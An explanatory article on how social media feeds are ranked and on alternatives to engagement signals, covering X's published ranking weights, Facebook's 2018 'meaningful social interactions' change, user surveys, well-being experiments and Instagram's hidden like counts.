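# Ranking by what users say they value: surveys, bridging, chronological feeds and user choice as alternatives to engagement

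## How feeds are ranked, and what could replace engagement as the signal

A social media feed is a list of posts or videos that an app assembles for one user, usually when the user opens it. Far more posts are available than anyone will read, so their order largely decides what people see. Early feeds put the newest post first. Instagram and Twitter stopped doing this in 2016, and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that most large platforms now rank mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement here means an action a user takes on an item: a click, a like, a comment, a share, or time spent watching.

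Companies rank by engagement because it brings people back. Critics object that people often click on, argue with or stare at things they would not choose on reflection. Companies and researchers have therefore tried other signals, alone or mixed with engagement. They have surveyed users, measured well-being, gone back to showing posts in chronological order, favoured items that opposing groups both approve of, and let users choose the ranking. Developers of AI assistants face a related choice when they decide which user reactions to train on.

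Much of the evidence on feed ranking is held inside companies. Cunningham and colleagues drew theirs from an eight-hour workshop in 2023, where 18 people discussed 20 propositions about ranking that the organisers had drafted. The participants came from seven large platforms, three universities and one institute, along with former employees of an eighth platform. The discussion was off the record, so Cunningham and colleagues report the group's view without naming platforms, and cite the public evidence they could find on each proposition. Much of that evidence comes from Facebook, because Frances Haugen leaked a large store of its internal documents in 2021. Cunningham and colleagues also believe that platforms underuse signals other than engagement, which could bias their account where it relies on what participants told them.

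### From candidate posts to a ranked list

X, the former Twitter, offers the clearest example of a ranking formula, because in August 2026 it published the working weights of its "For You" feed. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the code, traces a single request. Software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A machine-learning model then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate: the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and also quantities such as the number of seconds the user will spend looking. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

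Score = (weight 1 × prediction 1) + (weight 2 × prediction 2) + …

Fifty posts survive this stage and 35 reach the user.

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report on the release, listed the weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link. The negative weights are much larger, at −43.2 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will act, not a count of what other people have done. X's engineers added a note to the code to correct some readers' conclusion that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to matter. If a user has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.01 to the score and the report subtracts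 about 0.005.

Other rules then adjust the sum. A second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%, and a final pass spreads out similar posts. Facebook's feed works in broadly the same way. Meta, its owner, describes more than 100 prediction models that feed into a "relevance score", including one that estimates whether the user would find a post worth their time.

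The weights keep changing. Mick, a user who reads each code release, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December 2026, when a like counted 0.708. There is no agreed method for finding the weights that would keep the most users over the long run. Cunningham and colleagues explain that experiments can test only a small part of the possible combinations, because each experiment has to be large and long. Estimates from existing usage data are more precise, but they mix the effect of a post with differences between the people who saw it.

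### Four things "optimizing" can mean

The claim that a platform optimizes for engagement could refer to any of four levels that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish. The highest is the company goal, such as daily active users, revenue, or the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. The second is the goals of individual teams, which typically cover six to twelve months. Teams measure progress against a holdout, a group of users whom the company keeps on the older version. The third is the launch test, in which an engineer who wants to release a single change runs an A/B test for a week or two and compares clicks, views or quality between users with and without the change. The lowest is the weights in the ranking formula.

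These levels can conflict. A company whose goal is daily active users may weight comments heavily only because its analysts think comments bring people back. It may also add a survey prediction to the formula but still judge each launch by time spent, in which case it can raise the prediction's weight only if time spent doesn't fall too far. An announcement that a platform "uses surveys in ranking" could therefore mean a serious change of purpose or a very small adjustment.

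### The available signals

Cunningham and colleagues sort the measures that platforms use into six types.

| Signal | What it captures | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | An action on an item | Like, comment, watch time | The same action can express pleasure or anger |
| Retention | Whether users come back | Daily active users, sessions | Slow, and not tied to any one post |
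| Quality score | A rating of an item that is the same for every viewer | Scores for clickbait, spam or informativeness | Somebody has to define quality |
| Item-level survey | An answer about one item | "Is this post worth your time?" | Very few answers |
| User-level survey | An answer about the user's overall experience | Satisfaction, well-being | Most ranking changes barely move it |
| User control | A setting or button that alters the user's own feed | Mute, block, "see less like this" | On most platforms only a few percent of users touch them |

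Only a signal about an individual item can go directly into the ranking formula. Retention and user-level surveys describe a person over days or weeks, so they work better as goals or tests, and engineers then have to look for item-level predictions that correlate with them. Engagement also includes different kinds of action. Workshop participants thought that effortful or deliberate actions, such as writing a longer comment or bookmarking a post, contributed more to retention than passing ones. A company can therefore change its feed substantially while still ranking by engagement, by shifting weight from one action to another.

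### Why behaviour and stated wishes come apart

Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences (what people's behaviour suggests they want) rather than stated preferences (what they say they want when asked). In Hendrix's interview *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024), Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the workshop paper, called engagement an ambiguous signal because users click on an article before reading it, so the click can't show what they thought of it afterwards. Ravi Iyer, another co-author and a former Meta employee, described the gap between the two kinds of preference as "what they want versus what they want to want."

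Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and their co-authors surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and scored the posts in their feeds on the same scale. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts clashing with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with what they disagree with. X's published weights fit that explanation, since a predicted reply counted ten times as much as a predicted like in August 2026. People argue by replying, though they also reply to friends.

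*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Its participants set up feeds around values they chose, and the order of posts in those feeds had no correlation with the order in their engagement feeds. This suggests that engagement ranking is unrelated to those values, but only a negative correlation would show that it works against them.

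A stated preference is not necessarily the true one. People give flattering answers about themselves, and Stray himself argues that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something from it. A survey question about a single post also cannot capture a wish for balance across the feed. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed should put first. But they considered the feed as a whole, including its balance and range of perspectives, and some of their judgments were about what other people should see.

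### Predicting answers that nobody gave

No platform can ask every user about every post, so platforms usually train a model to predict survey answers. They show a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" on a small random sample of posts and users, then train the model on the answers, using features of the post, the user and past engagement. The model estimates how any user would answer about any candidate post, and the ranking formula includes that estimate with its own weight. The method is the same as for predicting clicks, but there are fewer survey answers than clicks to learn from. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) frames the task as learning from dense behavioural records while keeping the ranking in line with sparse questionnaire answers. Five of the seven platforms at the 2023 workshop already used item-level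 surveys for such models.

Surveying a random sample of users has an advantage over counting clicks and button presses. A small fraction of users often produces most of the engagement on a platform, and people can game a button they can press at will. The advantage shrinks if most people ignore the question, because those who reply select themselves. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, found that 98.8% of the rating prompts in their data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, went unanswered.

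The predictions are only modestly accurate. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in answers. A weak predictor can still be useful when there are thousands of posts to choose from, even if it is wrong about many individual posts. If the relationship is roughly linear, posts whose predicted scores are two standard deviations above average will, on average, score 0.4 standard deviations above average on the actual answers. Several platforms noted that the same model was more accurate on some subjects than on others, with cats and politics as examples of subjects that differed.

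Film ratings seem easier to predict. In the MovieLens data, recommender systems' predictions correlated with users' eventual ratings at 0.34 to 0.59, while users' own forecasts correlated at 0.69. Adding those forecasts to all the machine predictions and features cut the mean squared error by 26%, so users evidently know things about their tastes that their past behaviour does not show.

The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking whether a post makes the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They said it is hard to get any answer but a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales, because "worth your time" is a low bar, and this leaves the model little to learn from. YouTube dealt with this by extending the favourable end of one scale, which ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham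 and colleagues point out that a company can also try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a demotion it already wanted. Surveys move the judgment about what is good only partly to users, because the company still writes the questions.

### What a change costs

A small invented example shows how a survey prediction alters a feed. Suppose the ranking formula is

Score = P(like) + 5 × P(comment) + w × P(says worth the time)

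and two posts compete for the top place. Post A is a quarrel and post B is a guide.

| | P(like) | P(comment) | P(says worth the time) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, a quarrel | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.50 + 0.30w |
| Post B, a guide | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.25 + 0.70w |

With w = 0, the survey has no influence and the quarrel ranks first, scoring 0.50 to the guide's 0.25. Each unit of w raises the guide's score by 0.40 more than the quarrel's, so the guide ranks first once w exceeds 0.25 ÷ 0.40 = 0.625. Expected comments on the top post then fall from 0.08 to 0.02 per viewer.

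The survey predictions in this example are further apart than a weak model's would typically be. If half of all answers are favourable, a well-calibrated model with a correlation of 0.2 produces predictions with a standard deviation of only 0.10, so most would be fairly close to 0.50. If the model had predicted 0.45 for the quarrel and 0.55 for the guide, w would have to exceed 2.5 to change the order. A weak model therefore needs a large weight to affect the ranking, but that weight also magnifies its errors.

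The loss from a ranking change is the fall it causes in some measure of engagement or retention, compared with the unchanged formula, over a stated period. The choice of measure and period affects the result. For example, among a thousand viewers, the switch from A to B loses 60 comments but gains 50 likes, so whether it counts as a loss depends on which of the two a team measures.

Ranking for quality can reduce use at first but increase it later. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook used fewer quality scores to rank posts for a random group of users, which mostly meant less demotion of clickbait and of pages that exist to carry advertisements. These users saw about 0.4% more posts than others after a month, but were less active after two years. Similarly, when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered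 and risen above that of a holdout group.

The likely reason is that users click on a tempting but disappointing post right away, while the disappointment reduces their visits only later. A two-week launch test measures the clicks but mostly misses the lost visits. It can also miss any response from the people who make the posts, because they keep writing for the old formula while only a small share of users has the new one. Iyer told Hendrix that publishers had complained to Meta that its incentives led them to produce things they were not proud of. He also said it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept a loss in their current metrics for a gain that takes two years to appear.

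Losses in usage do not always reverse, however. In long-running experiments with chronological feeds, they lasted for months or years. The two reversals at Facebook and YouTube both involved quality scores. The evidence for item-level surveys is weaker. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

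## Facebook's 2018 change for "meaningful social interactions" and the measurement of well-being

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the company would redesign its News Feed to encourage interaction between people. It would show more posts from friends, family and groups, and fewer from businesses, brands and news media. Nieman Lab (2018) immediately predicted that publishers who relied on Facebook for traffic would suffer. Zuckerberg gave well-being as the reason for the change, citing research in which using social media to connect with people was linked to long-term happiness and health. Passively watching videos or reading articles, he wrote, might not have the same effects. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and some measures of engagement to fall.

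Facebook had no signal for well-being that it could use in a ranking formula, so it based the change on engagement. It counted comments, reshares and reactions and treated them as signs of meaningful interaction.

### A second motive

Facebook had another reason to want more comments. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal, reports from leaked internal memos and training videos that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. The number of original posts had been falling for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. They never established the cause of the decline, but concluded that video and other professionally made content was probably part of it. In one training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" to users and added that there was also a business reason to act, because people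 would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Digital Trends reported that Facebook lost 700,000 daily users in the United States and Canada in the last quarter of 2017.

The two motives are compatible, since a feed with more conversation could in principle help both users and the company. But they require different tests of success, because measuring well-being involves asking users how they are, while a fall in activity can be tracked by counting comments.

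The expected drop in time spent on Facebook did not have to mean less revenue. Zuckerberg said that time spent interacting with people in the feed was more profitable than time spent passively on video, according to WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018). He told investors in early 2018 that changes to the feed had cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day, a figure that Nieman Lab quoted from the earnings release. Some of those changes, including new rules for recommending videos, had begun the previous autumn (WBGO, 2018), so the figure does not measure the effect of the January announcement.

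### The point system

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz give the points that the company used to score it:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook organised the feed to produce as many points as possible, so MSI was a company goal and also shaped the ranking.

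One reason to weight comments heavily is that writing one takes effort, while a like takes almost none. But the points depend on the type of action and who is involved, so an insult can earn as many as a condolence. Before multipliers, 40 significant comments (1,200 points) outscore 1,000 likes. In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post entitled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If a tenth of those comments had counted as significant, they would have been worth as much as 48,000 likes.

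Facebook's staff later tried to separate good interactions from bad ones. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, an index of leaked documents compiled by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists a note on filtering bullying, excessive comments and engagement bait out of the metric, and another on using predicted anger to limit the influence of angry reactions.

### Effects on use, on feeds and on publishers

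Facebook's tests in August 2018 went largely as the company had hoped. Time spent fell, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Hagey and Horwitz also found a memo crediting the change with a benefit, because users considered posts shared by close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and those posts were more trustworthy.

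Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly during the summer of 2018, and many said the quality of their feeds had declined.

Publishers and political parties adapted to the new formula. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." Two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

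This evidence comes from people with something to gain. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and political parties may want to blame an algorithm for their own negative campaigning. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own output. Outside data are also hard to interpret. The research firm Constella Intelligence counted 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence. The complaints are more credible because Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar view using the company's data. They wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares" and that the heavy weighting of reshared material amplified angry voices.

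### Downstream predictions and the limit on repairs

The data scientists traced part of the problem to a component they called "downstream MSI". An ordinary engagement prediction estimates how the viewer will respond to a post, for example by commenting, while a downstream prediction estimates how other people will respond if the post later reaches them through a chain of reshares. Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of commenting on a post and a 2% chance of resharing it, and a reshare would bring ten further comments on average. The expected number of comments is then 0.05 from the viewer and 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 from people further along the chain. The post therefore ranks high in this viewer's feed mainly because of how other people will probably react to it.

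In early tests, reducing the downstream component for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020. It was already making similar changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed to Zuckerberg that the company go further. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to a test but did not think Facebook could apply the change broadly. She told colleagues, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

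That condition would have been hard for any such repair to meet. The proposal would stop rewarding some of the interactions that MSI counted, and Facebook would judge it by whether MSI, the metric in dispute, fell.

Facebook went further on politics in 2021. According to Meta's *Changes to News Feed in 2021* (2021), it first tested a feed with less political content in February, in response to users' feedback. In August the company said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post. Facebook removed all the weight on predicted comments and shares for civic content that year, according to an internal description quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, told the Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of engagement measures outweighed the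 benefits.

Backstrom also defended the original change, saying that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. Andy Stone, a spokesman, pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Zuckerberg replied, in remarks reprinted in GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More* in October 2021, that Facebook had reduced viral videos knowing that people would spend less time on the site, which a company that put profit first would not have done. People did spend less time on the site, but Zuckerberg did not mention the decline in comments or address the refusal to accept a loss of MSI in 2020, when people inside the company already knew about the harm from reshares.

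The turn away from passive video did not last. By October 2022, people spent more than half their time on the Facebook app watching videos, and Zuckerberg wanted to build a "discovery engine", according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg admits he missed a social networking trend* (2022).

### Did the change improve well-being?

To test whether the new ranking improved well-being, as it had said it would, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 and compared users who had the new ranking with a six-month holdout. Cunningham and colleagues, who found the result in the leaked documents, report no difference in general well-being. In another holdout test that year, the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating rose by 0.5%, which would raise a 20% share of users to 20.1%.

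An internal document from 2019 similarly reported that the shift to MSI had no significant effect, or a barely significant one, on satisfaction with the feed, its relevance, and whether it showed people who were important to the user. The last result is the most awkward for Facebook, because the purpose of the change was to show people their friends and family.

These results are consistent with the complaints from the summer of 2018. Unlike a holdout test, those complaints relied on users' memory of an earlier feed, and they may have reflected other things that had changed in the meantime.

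### Why broad measures hardly move

The platforms at the 2023 workshop had the same experience. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. On a five-point question with a standard deviation of one point, an effect of 0.05 equals one person in twenty answering one point higher while everyone else answers the same.

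A ranking change is likely to have only a small effect on well-being. Health, money, work and family account for much of how people feel, and a ranking change alters only part of one activity. Users with the old and new rankings also see many of the same posts. A small average effect can still include a larger effect on a few people. For example, if a change moved 5% of users by half a standard deviation and didn't affect the others, the average would move by only 0.025 standard deviations.

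Small effects need very large surveys. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation gives the number of people required in each:

n ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the true difference in standard deviations, and n is the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. An effect of 0.05 requires about 6,400 people per group, and an effect of 0.01 requires about 160,000. A company that tests many changes a month cannot survey that many people about each one, and outside researchers who reorder feeds with browser extensions have far fewer participants. General well-being is therefore a poor test for deciding whether to launch a change. It also cannot go into the ranking formula, because it describes a user rather than a post. From 2019 Facebook used a narrower question in the formula, whether a post was worth the user's time, which Sethuraman,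 Vallmitjana and Levin announced in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019).

Facebook's survey of 100,000 people was large enough for its null result to be informative. With groups of equal size, it would probably have detected an average effect of about 0.02 standard deviations. Holdouts are usually much smaller than the rest of the user base, and with 10,000 people in the holdout, the smallest effect it would probably have detected is about 0.03 standard deviations. So the new ranking probably did not noticeably change the average user's happiness within six months, although Zuckerberg had hoped it would make users happier.

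The result is much weaker evidence about effects on society. Users in the holdout had the old ranking, but they read posts by the same publishers and parties as everyone else, who were already writing for the new one. If Polish politics became nastier, it did so for both groups, so comparing them could not detect it. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about publishers' reactions in general. The leaked summaries also leave out much that a reader would need to judge the experiments. In *Academic Researchers Need Access to the Facebook Papers* (2021), researchers at New York University's CSMaP asked whether fuller analyses with research designs and statistical appendices existed.

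Using Facebook may affect well-being even if a study finds no effect from changing its ranking. In a 2020 study that Meta called Project Mercury, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025). Giving up the app is a much larger change than seeing its posts in a different order. The participants also knew they had given it up, which may have influenced their answers.

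### Hiding like counts on Instagram

Meta's other large experiment on well-being concerned the display of posts rather than their order. Under the name Project Daisy, Instagram hid the number of likes on other people's posts, while authors could still see their own. The company hoped to reduce anxiety and comparison among teenagers and, as its documents also put it, to show that it "cares about wellbeing". *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, reproduces the results from the leaked files. Younger users gave these average answers after seven weeks, with about 2,700 people in each group:

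| Question about the last seven days | Counts visible | Counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How much did you care about the number of likes you received? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |

Hiding the counts changed what people thought about likes but not how they felt about the feed in general. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* nevertheless credits the project with positive effects on teenagers' well-being. That fits the results on the narrower questions and younger users' opinion that hidden counts would make Instagram better for them, but it does not fit the result on the general question. Cunningham and colleagues report the same pattern from an internal Instagram study, in which hiding likes reduced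 negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being. One platform at their workshop concluded that "a narrow scope works", meaning that it is possible to reduce a specific bad experience, such as unwanted contact from strangers, but very difficult to raise well-being in general.

The Daisy survey was also far weaker evidence than the 2018 one. By the formula above, a survey with groups of 2,700 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.08 standard deviations or more. Ranking changes normally produce smaller effects, so the survey could easily have missed a modest benefit.

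The drawbacks were easier to measure. Likes on Instagram fell by 1.2%, comments by 2.1%, time spent by 0.3% and revenue by 1.0%, plus or minus 0.9 points. Meta's researchers tentatively recommended a launch in March 2020 but called it "a judgment call", and their arguments in favour included the enthusiasm of policymakers, journalists and academics. They advised against a launch on Facebook, where a test in Australia had done little to reduce users' concern about likes. A later document included a second option for Instagram, blocking the launch because it missed commercial targets. Instagram released the feature in May 2021 as a setting that users had to turn on.

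According to an internal document from 2021, which Cunningham and colleagues cite from a Massachusetts lawsuit, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in. When the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. Neither figure accurately measures what users wanted, because the first leaves out people who would have liked the setting but never found it, and the second includes people who did not care enough to change it. About 65% evidently did turn the counts back on, so many people had a use for them.

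Other optional protections have done no better. According to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*, George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's teen well-being team, testified in August 2026 that 0.165% of teenagers had enabled a prompt to take a break. In NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), Béjar compares such settings to an air bag that the driver must switch on before every trip.

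On August 26, 2026, Meta (2026) announced a settlement under which users under 18 in the participating states will by default see no like counts, on their own posts or anyone else's. Daisy let authors see their own counts, so its results are only a rough guide to the effects of this change. Attorneys general had alleged that Meta estimated the 1% loss of advertising revenue and then declined to hide the counts by default, while Meta has long maintained that the Daisy results were inconclusive. Meta will also share data from consenting users with an independent foundation for research on teenagers' well-being. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that a judge approved the agreement the same day and gave the company six months to make the product changes.

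## Facebook's "worth your time" and "bad for the world" surveys

In December 2015, Facebook was asking users about individual posts. According to *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015), Facebook asked people whether they would rather see a particular viral post or other posts. If enough people preferred the others, it could rank the viral post, such as a popular hoax, lower. The answers affected only the ranking of that post, but they did so in everyone's feed. From 2019, Facebook used surveys to estimate what each user would say about posts that had never appeared in a survey.

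### What Facebook asked, and how it used the answers

Sethuraman and colleagues describe four surveys that Facebook had announced by the end of May 2019. One asked people to list their closest friends. Another asked how interested they were in a Page they followed, and a third asked how important a group was to them. The fourth asked which posts were worth their time.

Facebook then looked for patterns in its data that correlated with the answers. People who named each other as close friends might appear in the same photos, react to the same posts or check in at the same places. For links, the company identified signs that someone might find one worthwhile and combined them with the type of post, its author and the engagement it had received. It used the resulting prediction to help rank the link in each user's feed. Facebook extended the method to photos and videos in August 2019. In July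 2020 it also began using surveys, together with hides and reports, to predict what a user would not want to see.

These predictions still use past engagement, but they can weigh it differently. If people tend to say that long quarrels were not worth their time, a model trained on their answers can give a post a lower score for having many angry comments, whereas a model trained to predict comments would give it a higher one.

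In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added the "worth your time" prediction to its ranking of political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to an internal document cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The survey question doesn't mention truth, so either people found much of the false material a poor use of their time, or the model picked up other features that false and disappointing posts share.

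Facebook may have kept the change. In *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list a leaked note headed "[LAUNCH] Civic Ranking: Engagement-Based Worth Your Time" and describe it as announcing an experiment to raise worthwhile political content. The heading suggests a launch and a model that relied heavily on engagement data, but the note may be about a different test. The published result doesn't include the effect on usage.

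### The "bad for the world" experiments

In 2020, Facebook also asked people whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". This question is about a post's effect on other people, while "worth your time" is about the user's own interests, and someone can enjoy a post they consider harmful. The question is also ambiguous, because a user could rate an accurate report of a massacre "bad for the world" and mean the massacre rather than the report.

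Facebook wanted the answers to support models that would demote content and so reduce unwanted negative experiences, according to an internal document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. Former employees have said that Facebook chose the question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook was using the tactic mentioned earlier, of looking for a survey question that would justify a demotion.

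The survey's first finding was that posts many users saw were more likely than others to be rated "bad for the world", especially the most-seen 1 or 2% of posts. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that this alarmed some employees. Ranking helps determine how many users see a post, so users thought worse, on average, of the posts that Facebook's system had spread most widely. This doesn't mean that most popular posts were harmful.

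The team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts in the feed. In early tests people saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. A summary on the company's internal network read "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". Because of that decrease, the team decided to try a different approach.

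In the second experiment, the model demoted more posts, but less strongly. A larger number of objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds than under the first version, but sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved this version.

An invented example suggests why the milder version might not reduce engagement. Suppose a divisive post scores 10 and the next three posts score 8, 7.8 and 7.5. Halving the divisive post's score to 5 would put it last, but cutting it by 10%, to 9, would leave it first. A 10% cut to the post scoring 8 would take it to 7.2 and move it from second place to fourth. Mild demotion therefore mainly reorders posts with similar scores and leaves a post with very high predicted engagement where it was. If the widely seen posts that users rated badly also had the highest engagement scores, the second version would have left many of them near the top of people's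 feeds.

Roose and colleagues don't say how much sessions or objectionable content fell, so we can't judge how favorable a tradeoff Facebook rejected. The decision would be harder to defend if the loss was one session in ten thousand than if it was one in fifty.

### The boost for trusted publishers after the 2020 election

The same month the team posted these results, Facebook made a more abrupt change to its feed. False claims about the presidential election were spreading, and employees proposed giving more weight to "news ecosystem quality", or NEQ, an internal score for news publishers based on signals about the quality of their journalism. The score did not predict survey answers, and it normally had little influence on ranking. Several days after the vote, Zuckerberg agreed to increase its weight. CNN, NPR and the New York Times became more visible, and highly partisan pages such as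 Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible.

Some employees asked whether Facebook could keep the "nicer news feed", although nobody was sure how it would affect the time users spent on Facebook. Guy Rosen, who led Facebook's integrity division, told reporters, "There has never been a plan to make these permanent." Facebook confirmed in December that it had reversed the change, according to Deccan Herald's *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources*.

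Rosen's statement is a believable account of the plan, since the boost was part of a set of emergency measures that Facebook had spent months preparing for a contested election. But the statement doesn't explain why the company preferred the usual mix of publishers once the emergency was over. One possible reason is political. A permanent boost would have committed Facebook to using its own secret score for news organisations at a time when conservatives were accusing it of bias.

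Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, cite an analysis of browsing by 1.3 million US desktop users. It found fewer daily visits to low-quality publishers after the change but little effect on their month-to-month traffic.

### More questions and a button to hide posts

In April 2021, Aastha Gupta announced in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* that Facebook would test surveys about which posts people found inspirational, so it could rank such posts higher. It would also ask whether people wanted more or fewer posts about topics such as cooking, sports or politics, and act on their collective answers. After hearing increasingly that people's feeds contained too much politics, the company also wanted to learn more about what they disliked. It planned to look at posts with many angry reactions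 and ask people what they wanted to see less of.

In the last test, Facebook added an X to the upper right corner of posts. Users could already hide a post, but tapping the X once would remove it and reduce the number of similar ones. Facebook finished launching the button in September 2021. Gupta wrote that engagement would remain one of many signals.

A hide button produces far more data than a survey, although it is still rarely used in comparison with the like button. Cunningham and colleagues report a Facebook analysis in which negative reactions received about 0.5% of the use that positive ones did. Facebook nevertheless used the X and similar feedback to train a model of the probability that a user would dislike a post, and added the model to ranking. Compared with a control group:

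| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Posts "worth your time" | +3.3% |
| Posts that help people understand political issues | +3.9% |
| Posts that lead to useful political discussions | +4.3% |
| Prevalence of viral inflammatory content | −8 to −10% |

Cunningham and colleagues date this work to 2022, but the papers were leaked from Facebook in 2021. So 2022 is probably the year they were published, and the experiment is older.

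In this experiment, Facebook ranked posts using button presses and then used survey answers to check whether the feed had improved. That is a more demanding test than adding a "worth your time" prediction to the formula and then asking people whether posts are worth their time, because the second approach ranks posts by the same question it is tested on. The main gap in the published results is the effect on sessions, which was the basis for Facebook's decision about the first "bad for the world" model.

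Facebook also found that it could identify low-quality content by looking for accounts that drew negative reactions from a diverse set of users. Using this information shifted answers to "is this high quality" by more than 2%. Diversity matters because users sometimes hide or report posts to harm an account or cause they oppose.

### Learning from very few answers

In October 2022 Facebook described another tool, which invited users to press "Show more" or "Show less" on some posts. Pressing a button temporarily changes the ranking score of that post and others like it. Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) also explains how the company used these responses to rank posts for people who had never pressed either button.

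The system represents each user and post as an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the person's tastes or the post's content. It builds the user's embedding from their profile and recent activity, and the post's from its text, images, author, comments and other features. Engineers first train the model on plentiful data, such as what people like and share, then adjust it using the much smaller set of "Show more" and "Show less" answers. The model also predicts answers for users who have given none, based on how people with a similar history responded.

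The engineers also had to decide how to treat views where the user pressed neither button. An ordinary engagement model treats an action as a positive example and its absence as a negative one. Suppose one view in a thousand leads to a press on either button, and 80% of the presses on post A are "Show more", against 20% on post B. An ordinary model would estimate the chance of "Show more" at 0.0008 for A and 0.0002 for B, a difference too small to have much effect on the feed. Meta instead trained the model only to distinguish "Show more" from "Show less", which in this example gives estimates of 0.80 and 0.20.

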